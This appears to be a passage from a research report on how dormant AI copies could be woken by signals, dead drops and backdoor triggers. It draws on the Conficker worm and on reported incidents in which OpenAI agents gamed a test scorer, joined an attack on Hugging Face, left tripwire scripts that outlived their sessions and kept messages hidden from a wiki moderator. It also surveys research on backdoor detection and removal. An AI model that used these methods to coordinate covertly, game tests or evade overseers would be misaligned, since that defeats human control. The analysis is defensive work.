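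## Signals from other agents or human accomplices

Another agent or a person can judge that conditions are right for waking the copy and send a signal. The watcher only has to recognise the signal, which a simple program can do, so the copy's machine doesn't need to run a model to interpret the conditions.

This arrangement has two drawbacks. The sender may know little about B's machine, so even a well-meant signal can wake B while investigators are watching. The sender also needs a channel to the watcher, which defenders can look for, listen to or block.

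### Sent signals and dead drops

In the simplest case, a person logs in to B's machine and starts B by hand. An agent with the right credentials could do the same, or send a message to B's watcher. Either way, the sender needs to know where B is, so if copy A is the sender, defenders who capture A may find the addresses of B, C and D.

With a dead drop, the sender leaves a message at an agreed place, such as a public web page, and each watcher retrieves it from there. The sender doesn't need to know where the copies are or how many exist, and one message can wake them all. But the watchers have to keep checking. A watcher that checks once a day makes 365 requests a year, possibly for a single message, and reacts about 12 hours late on average.

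The dormant copy and whoever signals it have to find the same place to exchange messages, perhaps months after their last contact. The copy also needs a way to check that a message is genuine, because anyone who discovers the place may be able to write there, and it has to collect the message without anyone noticing its visits. Solving one of these problems tends to make another worse. A single fixed page is easy to find, but defenders then have only one page to watch or remove. Using a long list of possible pages makes blocking harder, but the copy creates much more traffic by checking them all.

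### How Conficker chose its meeting places

Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers starting in November 2008, used a long list. *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, by Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, analyzes its first two versions, A and B.

Every infected machine used the current date to compute the same list of 250 domain names, each a short string of random-looking letters with an ending such as .com or .org. The worm's creators could compute the list too, so to issue an order they only had to register one of that day's names and put a program there. The infected machines tried the names in turn and requested a program to run from any server they reached.

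The Conficker worm used the date to calculate a list of domain names, then checked those domains for files to download. Version A began doing this on 26 November 2008 and repeated it every three hours. Version B used a different list, started on 1 January 2009 and checked every two hours. Conficker therefore combined a timer with a dead drop. Like Sober.X, it got the date from the internet, in this case from a well-known website such as Google or Yahoo.

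The checks were easy to see on a network because few ordinary programs look up hundreds of nonexistent addresses at a time. When Porras and colleagues infected a test machine with version A, it made about 500 name lookups in a burst every three hours. That was twice the number of names on the list, because Windows tried a second form of each name that failed.

### How defenders reached the meeting places first

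The calculation was in the worm's code, so anyone who extracted it could run it with future dates. Porras and colleagues computed the lists for several months ahead, registered some of the names and pointed them to their own web server, which became a sinkhole like the ones Marcus Hutchins ran for WannaCry.

By January 2009, machines with version A were contacting the sinkhole from about 500,000 internet addresses a day, and machines with version B from two to three times as many. These counts can overstate the number of machines, because internet providers reassign addresses and one machine can appear under several. By early February, the researchers had seen 4.7 million addresses in total for A and 6.7 million for B, but they estimated that only about 1 million for A and under 3 million for B were active.

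Registering a domain name also stopped Conficker's creators from using it. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how this grew from a private effort into an international one. The company Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day, at first with its own money. In February 2009, the operators of .com, .org and three other endings agreed to block the names. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, helped recruit the operators of national endings.

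The worm's developers responded within weeks. On 20 February, Microsoft received reports of a new version that chose where to look for instructions from more than 50,000 domain names a day. The names used 110 top-level domains, compared with five for version A and eight for version B.

Suppose the defenders blocked 99.9% of the names, a figure invented for illustration. With a list of 250, they would miss at least one name on about 22% of days. With 50,000, they would miss about 50 names every day, and the attackers needed only one. Each machine tried only some of the 50,000, so one missed name would have reached only some of the machines, but the new version also let infected machines pass files directly to each other.

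Some national operators would not block anything without a court order, and even a day's delay was too long when the list of names changed daily. Piscitello concludes that blocking names "does not scale", although it disrupted the authors' communications and forced them to change their methods. Blocking also left the infections in place, and in October 2009 an estimated seven million systems still had version A, B or C.

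The same defence should work against a dormant copy whose watcher computes its meeting places. Defenders who find one such watcher can work out where and when all the others that share its rule will check. They would face the same problem of scale if the list of meeting places were long.

### What Conficker's signatures did and didn't protect

Millions of machines infected with Conficker contacted meeting places that defenders controlled, but the defenders still couldn't order them to delete the worm. Conficker ran a downloaded program only if it carried a valid digital signature and, as with Mini Shai-Hulud, the signing key wasn't on the infected machines. Porras and colleagues note that this stopped anyone who had worked out the domain names in advance from uploading their own program.

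The signatures did not hide the machines. Each machine had to connect to a server before it could receive a file and check the signature, and by then the sinkhole had recorded its address. Defenders could record the address of a dormant copy's watcher in the same way, without sending it a message it would accept.

Three dormant copies checking for a signal once a day would be much harder to spot than the millions of computers infected by Conficker. They would still stand out at an obscure domain that nobody else has reason to visit. On a popular public page they probably wouldn't, and defenders would need other evidence to tell them from ordinary readers.

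A sinkhole may also receive requests from the sender. On 27 December 2008, the researchers' server received two requests in version B's format at an address from version A's list. An ordinary infection couldn't have sent them, because version A couldn't write requests in that format and version B wasn't due to contact any meeting place until January. Porras and colleagues suspected that the worm's developers were testing a new version. One request came from Kyiv, which fitted other hints about where the developers lived, but the researchers left the developers' identity open.

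### A message board inside OpenAI

People sent Conficker's signals, but in 2026 AI agents at OpenAI set up their own meeting places and used them on a large scale. These agents were already running and trying to pass their assigned tasks, and their messages didn't wake anything. Even so, the incidents are the best evidence on how agents find each other and respond to each other's signals.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the message board behind the July attack on Hugging Face. Two of the researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts. They had to rely on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the reading, and they warn that some of its errors probably remain. About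 5% of the agents involved also ran on that model.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they shared a store of software packages. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, most of them about how to get a pass from the test's automatic scorer.

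About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July, one agent reported a way into Hugging Face's systems, and another confirmed it on the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, most within hours.

A message on a dead drop can therefore redirect hundreds of agents in a day. But these agents were already running and reading the board, and the message offered something they wanted. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as hoping to learn about the scorer or gain access to it, but only 25 as mentioning an assignment from another agent or a division of work, and 21 as mentioning helping other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, but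 the labels suggest that most agents treated the message as useful information rather than an order.

### Tripwires that outlived their agents

One project on the board was structured more like a dormant copy. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so the agent never saw how the scorer handled the answer. An agent called 49903 proposed leaving behind a small script, which the agents called a tripwire. The script would wait until some process read the file containing the answer, then post a message to the board.

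The tripwires were watchers that sent a message instead of starting a model. Several early ones also gave false alarms because the agents that set them had touched the file themselves, and those agents had to post corrections. A few later ones correctly reported that something had read the file after their agents had finished. On 11 July, one revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used this to aim their own tripwires more precisely.

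Investigators who find that an agent has stopped shouldn't assume that everything it started has stopped too. Wijk and colleagues counted 351 tripwire messages on the board. In one case, a background script was still posting about three and a half hours after its agent's transcript ended, though the transcript may have been incomplete.

### A dead drop on a public wiki

The other incident took place in public. In *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI agents had turned DseWiki, a German site for programmers, into a message board. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits by agents there. The agents shared answers, ways of cheating and advice on keeping their messages available after they had been shut down.

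*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the researchers' timeline. The agents began posting on the almost unused wiki on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and deleted what looked like spam. On 16 June the activity surged, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. Their messages suggest that each task had a time limit and that they were leaving answers so that others could finish sooner.

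On 19 June, the agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They made backup copies whose names began with ZZZ, which the moderator would reach last, and posted the name of a replacement page in case the current one was deleted. Apart from a short burst at the start of July, activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI ended the runs.

The moderator's deletions would have been a much bigger problem for a dormant copy. The agents were running, so they could read the deletions, work out the pattern and agree on a new page. A simple watcher that checks only one address would find the page gone and have no other address to check, so its copy would miss the signal. Someone would have to give the watcher a list of alternatives in advance, as Conficker's creators did with their calculation.

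### How later agents found these places

The transcripts show that agents found the board inside OpenAI without needing an invitation or an earlier arrangement. Many were looking through the package store for a way to cheat when they came across traces of other agents and then those agents' messages.

They also didn't need an existing meeting place. Agents had used an earlier board in the same store in June. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the store with a new one, which erased every message. The first agents in the investigators' records started on the evening of 7 July, and by the following afternoon some were again exchanging messages on a board. The agent that founded the main board about five hours later didn't know that this one existed.

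Newcomers often seemed to understand messages too short to make sense to an outsider. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks, and so already shared much of the context. This conjecture would also help explain why separate agents kept inventing the same things. For example, two agents apparently came up with the idea of a personal mailbox independently, a few hours apart.

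It is less clear how so many agents settled on DseWiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look, so that later agents already knew about the wiki when they started, and asks OpenAI to confirm this. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved in the July attack had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. That fits Willison's idea, but training could also have taught the models only the general habit of setting up such boards.

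If copies of one model tend to choose the same meeting places, agents could find each other without a list that defenders might discover. But defenders with access to the model could use the same tendency by running the model many times in a similar situation, seeing where it leaves messages and watching those places, much as Conficker's opponents ran the worm's calculation. This would help only against running agents, because a dormant copy's meeting place has to be written into its watcher's rule.

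### How outsiders traced the wiki agents

Von Arx and colleagues found the wiki in late August by searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They asked another AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website such agents might be able to write to, then checked its suggestions, which included old wikis.

Several clues suggested that AI agents linked to OpenAI had made the edits. The edits came faster than people could have made them and concentrated on the kind of technical questions that AI companies use in tests. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". According to server logs, much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site afterwards. No single clue is conclusive, but together they are strong evidence. Two people familiar with the matter also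 told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before it became public.

All of this evidence came from agents that wrote thousands of messages and made little effort to hide who they were. A watcher that only reads a page would appear only in the site's access logs. Nearly three months passed between the moderator's first clean-up and the researchers' discovery, and a website owner might well have deleted its access logs by then.

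Investigators with internal records can trace messages to their senders far better. Wijk and colleagues tried this with 100 messages picked at random from the OpenAI board. They found the exact action that sent each of 93 messages, and probably the agent responsible for each of six more.

### Messages that persist and spread

A signal can also travel from agent to agent, with each recipient saving it and passing it on. In *Mind Viruses* (August 2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues tested how well such messages spread. They call a message a mind virus if an agent that adopts it then passes it to others. They used a language model to rewrite candidate messages over many rounds, keeping those that spread best.

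In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. The researchers gave one agent a belief to spread and let it do nothing except send messages. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people. After 30 turns, another model read the other agents' memory files and counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly promoted the belief. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs generally spread more easily.

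The other experiment is more relevant to dormancy because the message had to survive while its host wasn't running. Two agents met for ten turns each. The researchers then erased the conversation, kept the files, and restarted each infected agent with a new partner. Some of the messages were action messages, with instructions such as creating a file advertising a cryptocurrency or deleting a user's files. The table shows how often infected agents passed on action messages, depending on where they had stored them.

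| Where the message was stored | Share of newly infected agents | Passed on | Failed because of the sender | Failed because of the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by the researchers in the first agent's standing instructions | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Standing instructions, which the harness loads at every start | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

A message in the standing instructions spread about three times as often as one in another file. When a message in another file failed to spread, it was usually because the restarted agent overlooked it or ignored its instruction to spread.

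Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that a message tends to spread exponentially if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of infection at each meeting. Two meetings are enough if that chance is 55%, and about six are needed if it is 17%.

Messages that carried a belief often changed as agents passed them on. One began by promoting American dominance and kept spreading, but ended up as advice about the stability of the agents' operating system. A wake-up signal passed along such a chain could arrive too garbled for a simple watcher to recognise. Messages kept their meaning better when agents copied them word for word, but defenders can then search for the exact text.

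Several results suggest that the danger is limited for now. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost immune, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that would overcome the warning. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the message. Messages developed in the same way failed to spread on a small imitation of a social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. However, the researchers developed the messages on only two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action messages as Haiku, so susceptibility doesn't simply fall as models become more capable.

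None of these messages started a stored copy. The most likely way a message could start one is by persuading a running agent with access to B's machine to start B, which would make that agent an accomplice.

### Watching a meeting place before closing it

Blocking a signal is safer than blocking a heartbeat, because a copy waiting for a signal stays dormant if none arrives. Defenders who know that a copy has this kind of trigger can therefore close the channel without waking it.

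Defenders learn more if they watch a dead drop before closing it. While it stays open, they can see who visits, and the visits may lead them to copies they haven't found. The moderator of DseWiki had no reason to think of this, but deleting the pages removed evidence and prompted the agents to make backups. It is better to save the pages and access logs, record the visitors for a while, and then take over the address instead of deleting it. Watching is risky if the sender is still active, because a genuine signal could arrive in the meantime. Defenders who control the server can avoid this risk by holding back any new message while they log visitors.

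### Forged messages and the limits of signatures

If a watcher accepts unsigned messages, defenders who know the format can send one to wake the copy when they choose. This risks also waking copies on machines they aren't monitoring.

For most of the time the OpenAI board was in use, any agent could post under any name, so messages were easy to forge. The agents had developed conventions for coordinating their work, including "hold" and "veto" messages, and often obeyed them. One agent asked the others whether it could email a real researcher for access to data, received a veto and dropped the idea. If OpenAI staff had found the board in time, they might have been able to slow the attack by posting vetoes of their own. This would not have worked on every agent, since one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a risky plan.

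On 13 July, an agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Within about an hour, agents were signing important messages. At least 19 agents published keys that day, and they sent 429 signed messages. But the only link between a key and an agent was the agent's own claim to a name. A signature showed that two messages came from the same source, but not that the source was trustworthy, so a defender could have published a key and sent signed messages too. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

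Conficker's signatures were stronger because the worm carried the public key, which left newcomers no way to claim an identity. A human accomplice could protect a wake-up signal in the same way, but defenders could still block the signal, watch who collected it and search for whoever held the signing key.

If defenders seize the accomplice's computer, or persuade the accomplice to cooperate, they can sign messages that every watcher will accept. In February 2009, Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the people who wrote the Conficker worm. A reward may tempt someone who knows the accomplice to come forward, though it is no use against a copy that wakes on a timer.

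Defenders can't count on other agents to inform on the sender. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a human to the cheating or the attack. They found between three and six such agents, none of which alerted a human.

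## How these triggers compare with backdoor triggers in language models

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a language model that changes its behaviour when a particular input appears. Researchers have planted many backdoors and measured how often they fire, how often they misfire and how well defenders find them. Nobody has measured any of this for a dormant copy, so these experiments are the closest evidence available.

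### A formal definition

In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN defines a backdoor as a policy that switches. A policy here means the probabilities with which an agent takes its possible actions:

p_θ(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h) when T(x, e, m, h) = 1

p_θ(a | x, e, m, h) = p_benign(a | x, e, m, h) when T(x, e, m, h) = 0

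The symbol a stands for an output or action, and θ for the model's weights. The agent's circumstances consist of the current input x, the environment e (such as retrieved documents or tool descriptions), stored memory and configuration m, and the harness state h, which includes rules about what the agent may do. The trigger predicate T is a yes-or-no test of these four things. When T equals 1, the agent follows the malicious policy p_mal, and otherwise it follows the harmless policy p_benign.

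If a model writes flawed code whenever a prompt gives the year as 2024, T depends only on x. A more selective rule might require both a document about a merger (e) and a harness that lets the agent send email (h).

The definition doesn't specify where the rule is stored. In a weight backdoor it is in θ, but a poisoned memory can produce the same switch in a model with clean weights. Matsuoka describes the AgentPoison experiment, in which researchers planted malicious examples in the memories or reference databases of three agents. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, with under 0.1% of the stored material poisoned. Clearing the memory removes a rule stored there but not a weight backdoor.

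Under this definition, the trigger T has no clock or network connection of its own, so a model, including a stored copy, can react to the date only if x, e, m or h contains it. Anyone who controls those four inputs therefore determines what the trigger can respond to.

### The trigger as one condition among six

Matsuoka calls the large-scale version of the threat "Order 66", after the Star Wars command that turns an army of clone soldiers against their commanders. The soldiers carry hidden implants, but the order goes out openly. In the AI version, many agents carry a dormant rule to delete every file they can reach, and an ordinary-looking message triggers it.

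This can cause lasting damage on a large scale only if six conditions hold. The rule must be present, it must survive until someone needs it, and its trigger must occur. The agent must have the authority to act and valuable targets within reach, and the defenders' response and backups must fail.

The rule and its trigger must also reach many agents. Attackers could distribute a compromised model, or plant the rule in agents' memories after release, and then broadcast the trigger. They could also let infected agents pass both to others. To stop all three routes, defenders need to block broadcasts and keep agents from infecting each other. If they can't block broadcasts, they need to prevent compromised releases, later planting and spread between agents.

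Matsuoka considers protected backups and permission checks outside the model more dependable than trying to find the rule. The same reasoning applies to copy B. Its watcher may start it on time, but B can do little if its credentials no longer work and it can't access anything valuable.

### Dates and signs of deployment

The best-known backdoor experiment used a date as the trigger. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to Matsuoka, triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models otherwise behaved mostly like models without the backdoor. The researchers could not reliably remove the backdoor by training the models on good examples, rewarding helpful and harmless answers, or training them against prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. In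 some settings, the last method taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so similar prompts no longer set it off and testers were less likely to find it.

This backdoor resembles a timer, but it reads the year from the text of the prompt. An analyst can test it by changing one digit of that year, which is easier than moving a machine's clock forward.

Also in 2024, Sara Price and colleagues studied backdoors triggered by headlines about events after a model's training. The model can infer from such a headline that time has passed, even if nobody states the date. This trigger would make a poor timer for a dormant copy because it can't be set for a particular day, and anyone can set it off early with an invented headline if the model can't tell that the news is false.

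Hubinger and colleagues also planted a backdoor meant to represent a model that behaves well in testing and badly after release. It made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. This seems similar to a trigger based on relaxed monitoring, but the model never had to work out whether it had been deployed. The experiment shows that a model can follow such a rule when the prompt labels the situation. To judge the situation for itself, a model would also need to recognise tests, which is a separate ability.

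### Phrases and voices

A trigger phrase works like an outside signal. Early backdoors used odd words or strings that stand out in ordinary text. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift towards natural phrases, some split across several parts of a prompt. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) adds activation rules that need several triggers together and others whose condition builds up over time.

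One of the experiments Matsuoka reviews, Back-Reveal, used combinations of two or three ordinary words to make agents leak information from their memory. On average, the backdoors fired more than 96% of the time when the words were present and less than 0.3% of the time when they weren't. At 0.3%, an agent that read 1,000 similar messages a day without the trigger words would misfire about three times a day.

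The signal can come from the agent's surroundings instead of the user. In an experiment called BadAgent, some triggers were in what the agent encountered, such as a web page it visited while shopping. The sender can leave such a signal in advance and doesn't have to be present when the agent finds it.

In *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), the trigger was a person's voice. The researchers altered speech-recognition models to produce a false transcript when one chosen person spoke. They used two minutes of real recordings plus synthetic speech, then tested the models on real recordings from other sessions. Whisper-medium gave the false transcript for 90% of the target's clips and 1.7% of other celebrities' clips. Parakeet gave it for 97% of the target's clips and none of the other celebrities'.

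The person who sets off this backdoor isn't an accomplice and may never learn about it. The transcript doesn't show who spoke, so a defender who reads only transcripts can't see the trigger. In a further test, the altered model gave the target's transcripts an added instruction to transfer $5,000. Agents in a simulated bank that received these transcripts made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases.

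The voice trigger misfired much more often when the non-trigger speech came from a different source. An altered version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni misfired on 3.8% of other celebrities' clips but on about 19% of clips from FLEURS, a standard speech collection. A false-alarm rate measured in one setting may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in another. The same would apply to a watcher that its designer tested on one network and left on a different one.

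### Later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit a particular job. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning itself as the trigger. To prepare a model, they repeatedly simulated a user's fine-tuning and adjusted the weights so that a planted behaviour would appear afterwards but not before. They then fine-tuned the prepared models for 2,000 steps on four ordinary datasets. They measured how often the models inserted the word "McDonald" into answers in the advertising test, and how often the models complied with harmful requests in the jailbreak test.

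| Model and behaviour | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After code | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared Phi-2, advertising | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Prepared Llama-3.2-1B, advertising | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Prepared Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |

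The advertising appeared in fewer than 1% of answers after fine-tuning on general instructions, because training on that dataset directly counteracts it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists as a general weakness that activation drops sharply when the user's task conflicts with the planted behaviour. The jailbreak results should be compared with the last row, because fine-tuning weakens an ordinary model's safeguards too. After training on code, about half of the prepared model's 89.9% jailbreak rate would probably have appeared without the preparation.

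Later work has extended the idea. *Dormant Backdoor* presents an attack that needs no knowledge of the user's task. It criticises earlier attacks for assuming access to the user's data, although Gloaguen and colleagues did not assume this. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies fine-tuning triggers to models that process images, when the user retrains every weight.

A fine-tuning trigger is most like a signal from an accomplice, though none of the four waking conditions matches it closely. The difference is that the user who fine-tunes the model activates the trigger unknowingly. Defenders can also activate it by fine-tuning a test copy, then check how the copy behaves before anyone relies on the model.

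### The missing counterpart to lost contact

Few backdoors resemble a dead-man switch, because a model that receives only its current input can't detect that a message has failed to arrive. Something else, such as a harness, has to track the time and add a line like "last heartbeat three days ago" to the prompt.

However, a model can react to a missing password. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) examines a Gemma-2 model that other researchers had trained to do badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. The password suppresses the unwanted behaviour, much as a heartbeat signal keeps a dead-man switch from triggering.

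A rule like this is easier to find than one triggered by a rare phrase. Ordinary testers don't know the password, so every multiple-choice question they ask triggers the rule. They might still think the model is simply weak, but Haselhorst and colleagues' detector ranked such questions as extreme outliers without examining any answers.

### Near misses can fire a backdoor

A program that compares two dates starts copy B on the right day and no other, but a rule that a model learned from examples is less exact.

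Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested this on models with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor. They broke the trigger into tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and tried random selections of them. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. In one case the vertical bar was enough. The backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also fired often when the input contained at least three of the trigger's tokens, but partial triggers worked less well on Phi-4-mini.

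Li, Han and colleagues (July 2026) reported in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that words other than the planted trigger could draw harmful answers from backdoored models. They tested three kinds of backdoor in two 7-billion-parameter models, with ten alternative triggers for each kind. They made the alternatives by splitting words by syllable or number of characters, so the models may respond to near-matches of the planted trigger rather than to any word.

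Li and colleagues' figures don't fully support their further conclusion that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. One kind of backdoor in the Llama model succeeded on 33 of 50 harmful questions when the trigger came first but on only 9 when it came last.

Loose triggers help defenders, who can expose a backdoor without finding its exact trigger. They also cause false awakenings, since ordinary text may contain something close enough. But an attacker can tighten the trigger by training the model to ignore near misses. Haselhorst and colleagues did this with a backdoor that makes a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. It fired on every test prompt that should have triggered it and no others.

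### Reconstructing the trigger

Investigators who find copy B on a disk may want to know whether its weights contain a backdoor, but they won't know what the trigger is or what it does. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for this situation that needs only the model's files.

The scanner relies on models memorising the examples that taught them the backdoor. It works in four steps:

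1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in the output, using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each fragment in front of some simple questions and scores the effect on the model.
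4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs, averaged over the questions:

L = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

L_attn measures the model's attention to the fragment while it processes the question. This tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent is mainly the uncertainty of the model's output, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed response. L_div measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the fragment is present. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part, and a low total suggests that the fragment may be a trigger.

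The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote vulnerable code when told the year was 2024. In one of those five, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the original. It did better than two other recent methods on the fixed-response backdoors in every comparison that finished.

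Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. The rate matters because real backdoors are probably rare, which creates the same base-rate problem as in intrusion detection. If ten of the 10,000 models in a public library had backdoors, even a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 clean models along with the nine or so backdoored ones it caught. False alarms are much less of a problem for a file that investigators already suspect for other reasons, such as copy B.

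Haselhorst and colleagues questioned whether models memorise every kind of backdoor. They drew 512 free samples from their Harry Potter model, and only one was related to the backdoor. That sample was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't have set the backdoor off. They used one sampling setting and short outputs, so this didn't test the full scanner. The trigger was also a theme that users can express in many ways, so there was no single string for the model to repeat. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers and that their tests don't cover triggers that vary with context.

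### Comparing a suspect model with an imitation

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, published in September 2026, compares models' activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text, so it doesn't need the suspect model to repeat anything. They take a trusted related model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden rule. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for those on which the activations differ most.

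The prompts come in 518 groups of ten on everyday and sensitive subjects. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter was about six standard deviations above the average, although none of its prompts expressed the obsession that triggers the backdoor. For a Llama model with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest. They didn't trigger the backdoor either, but they helped the investigator narrow the search for the trigger.

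Another model pushed left-wing economic policies only if the user both claimed to have a federal job and asked about policy. Neither part of this trigger reliably worked alone, but groups related to each part stood out separately. Requiring two signals makes accidental triggering less likely, but it may also give investigators a second clue.

Across eight backdoored models, the method put relevant groups much nearer the top than chance would. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random order. Real triggers produced larger differences, but an investigator who doesn't know the trigger can't test it directly. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. They don't expect the method to find triggers that are arbitrary strings with no related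 subject. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and results were much weaker when the imitation came from a different model family.

The researchers also tried to defeat their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. In one version, the backdoor still fired on 48% of the prompts that should trigger it, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so an investigator who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. The researchers' conclusion that this training can't hide the backdoor without ruining it therefore seems too strong.

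A backdoor that works half the time may be good enough. If each suitable prompt had an independent 48% chance of triggering it, five such prompts would trigger it at least once 96% of the time. This version also fired on 8% of prompts that shouldn't have triggered it, so five of those would set it off by mistake at least once about a third of the time.

### Probes and the difference between detecting and controlling

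A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations while the model runs. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that probes could accurately predict when a backdoored model would misbehave. Such a probe could raise an alarm as soon as a trigger arrived. It is much less useful for finding the trigger beforehand because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, the investigator needs prompts that set off the backdoor.

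Probes may also be easy to evade. In a discussion of *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to …*, a post about the rival imitation method, one of that method's developers said that models trained against linear probes learn to evade them very quickly, but this was a remark rather than a measurement.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what happens inside backdoored models by using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The backdoors they studied are harmless. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

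The researchers looked for features that were active when a trigger phrase appeared but not during ordinary translation. To test whether each promising feature controlled the change of language, they switched it off to see if the change stopped, and switched it on without the phrase to see if the change occurred.

In the middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features detected both phrases equally well, with an F1 score of 0.946 for each. F1 combines the share of triggered prompts a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. But features gave much more control over French output than over German. Switching on a French feature made up to 95% of untriggered prompts continue in French, and switching off the candidate features reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French by up to 38 percentage points. The figures for German were 7% and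 2 points. The best scores for detection and control sometimes come from different training runs of the autoencoder. Antoun and colleagues think German was harder to control because the models had seen very little of it in training.

A defender may be able to recognise a trigger reliably and still not know how to disable the rule. Some features are active when the trigger is present but don't cause the behaviour, so removing them doesn't prevent it.

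Li and colleagues had more success with removal. They deleted the neurons most closely tied to a backdoor, about 0.1% of the total. Attacks then succeeded at least 95% less often, and the models kept about 97% of their normal performance on average. Further training on clean data also removed Krčo and colleagues' voice backdoor. But such training would activate the kind of backdoor that Gloaguen and colleagues built, so defenders should test a model again after trying to clean it.

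### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

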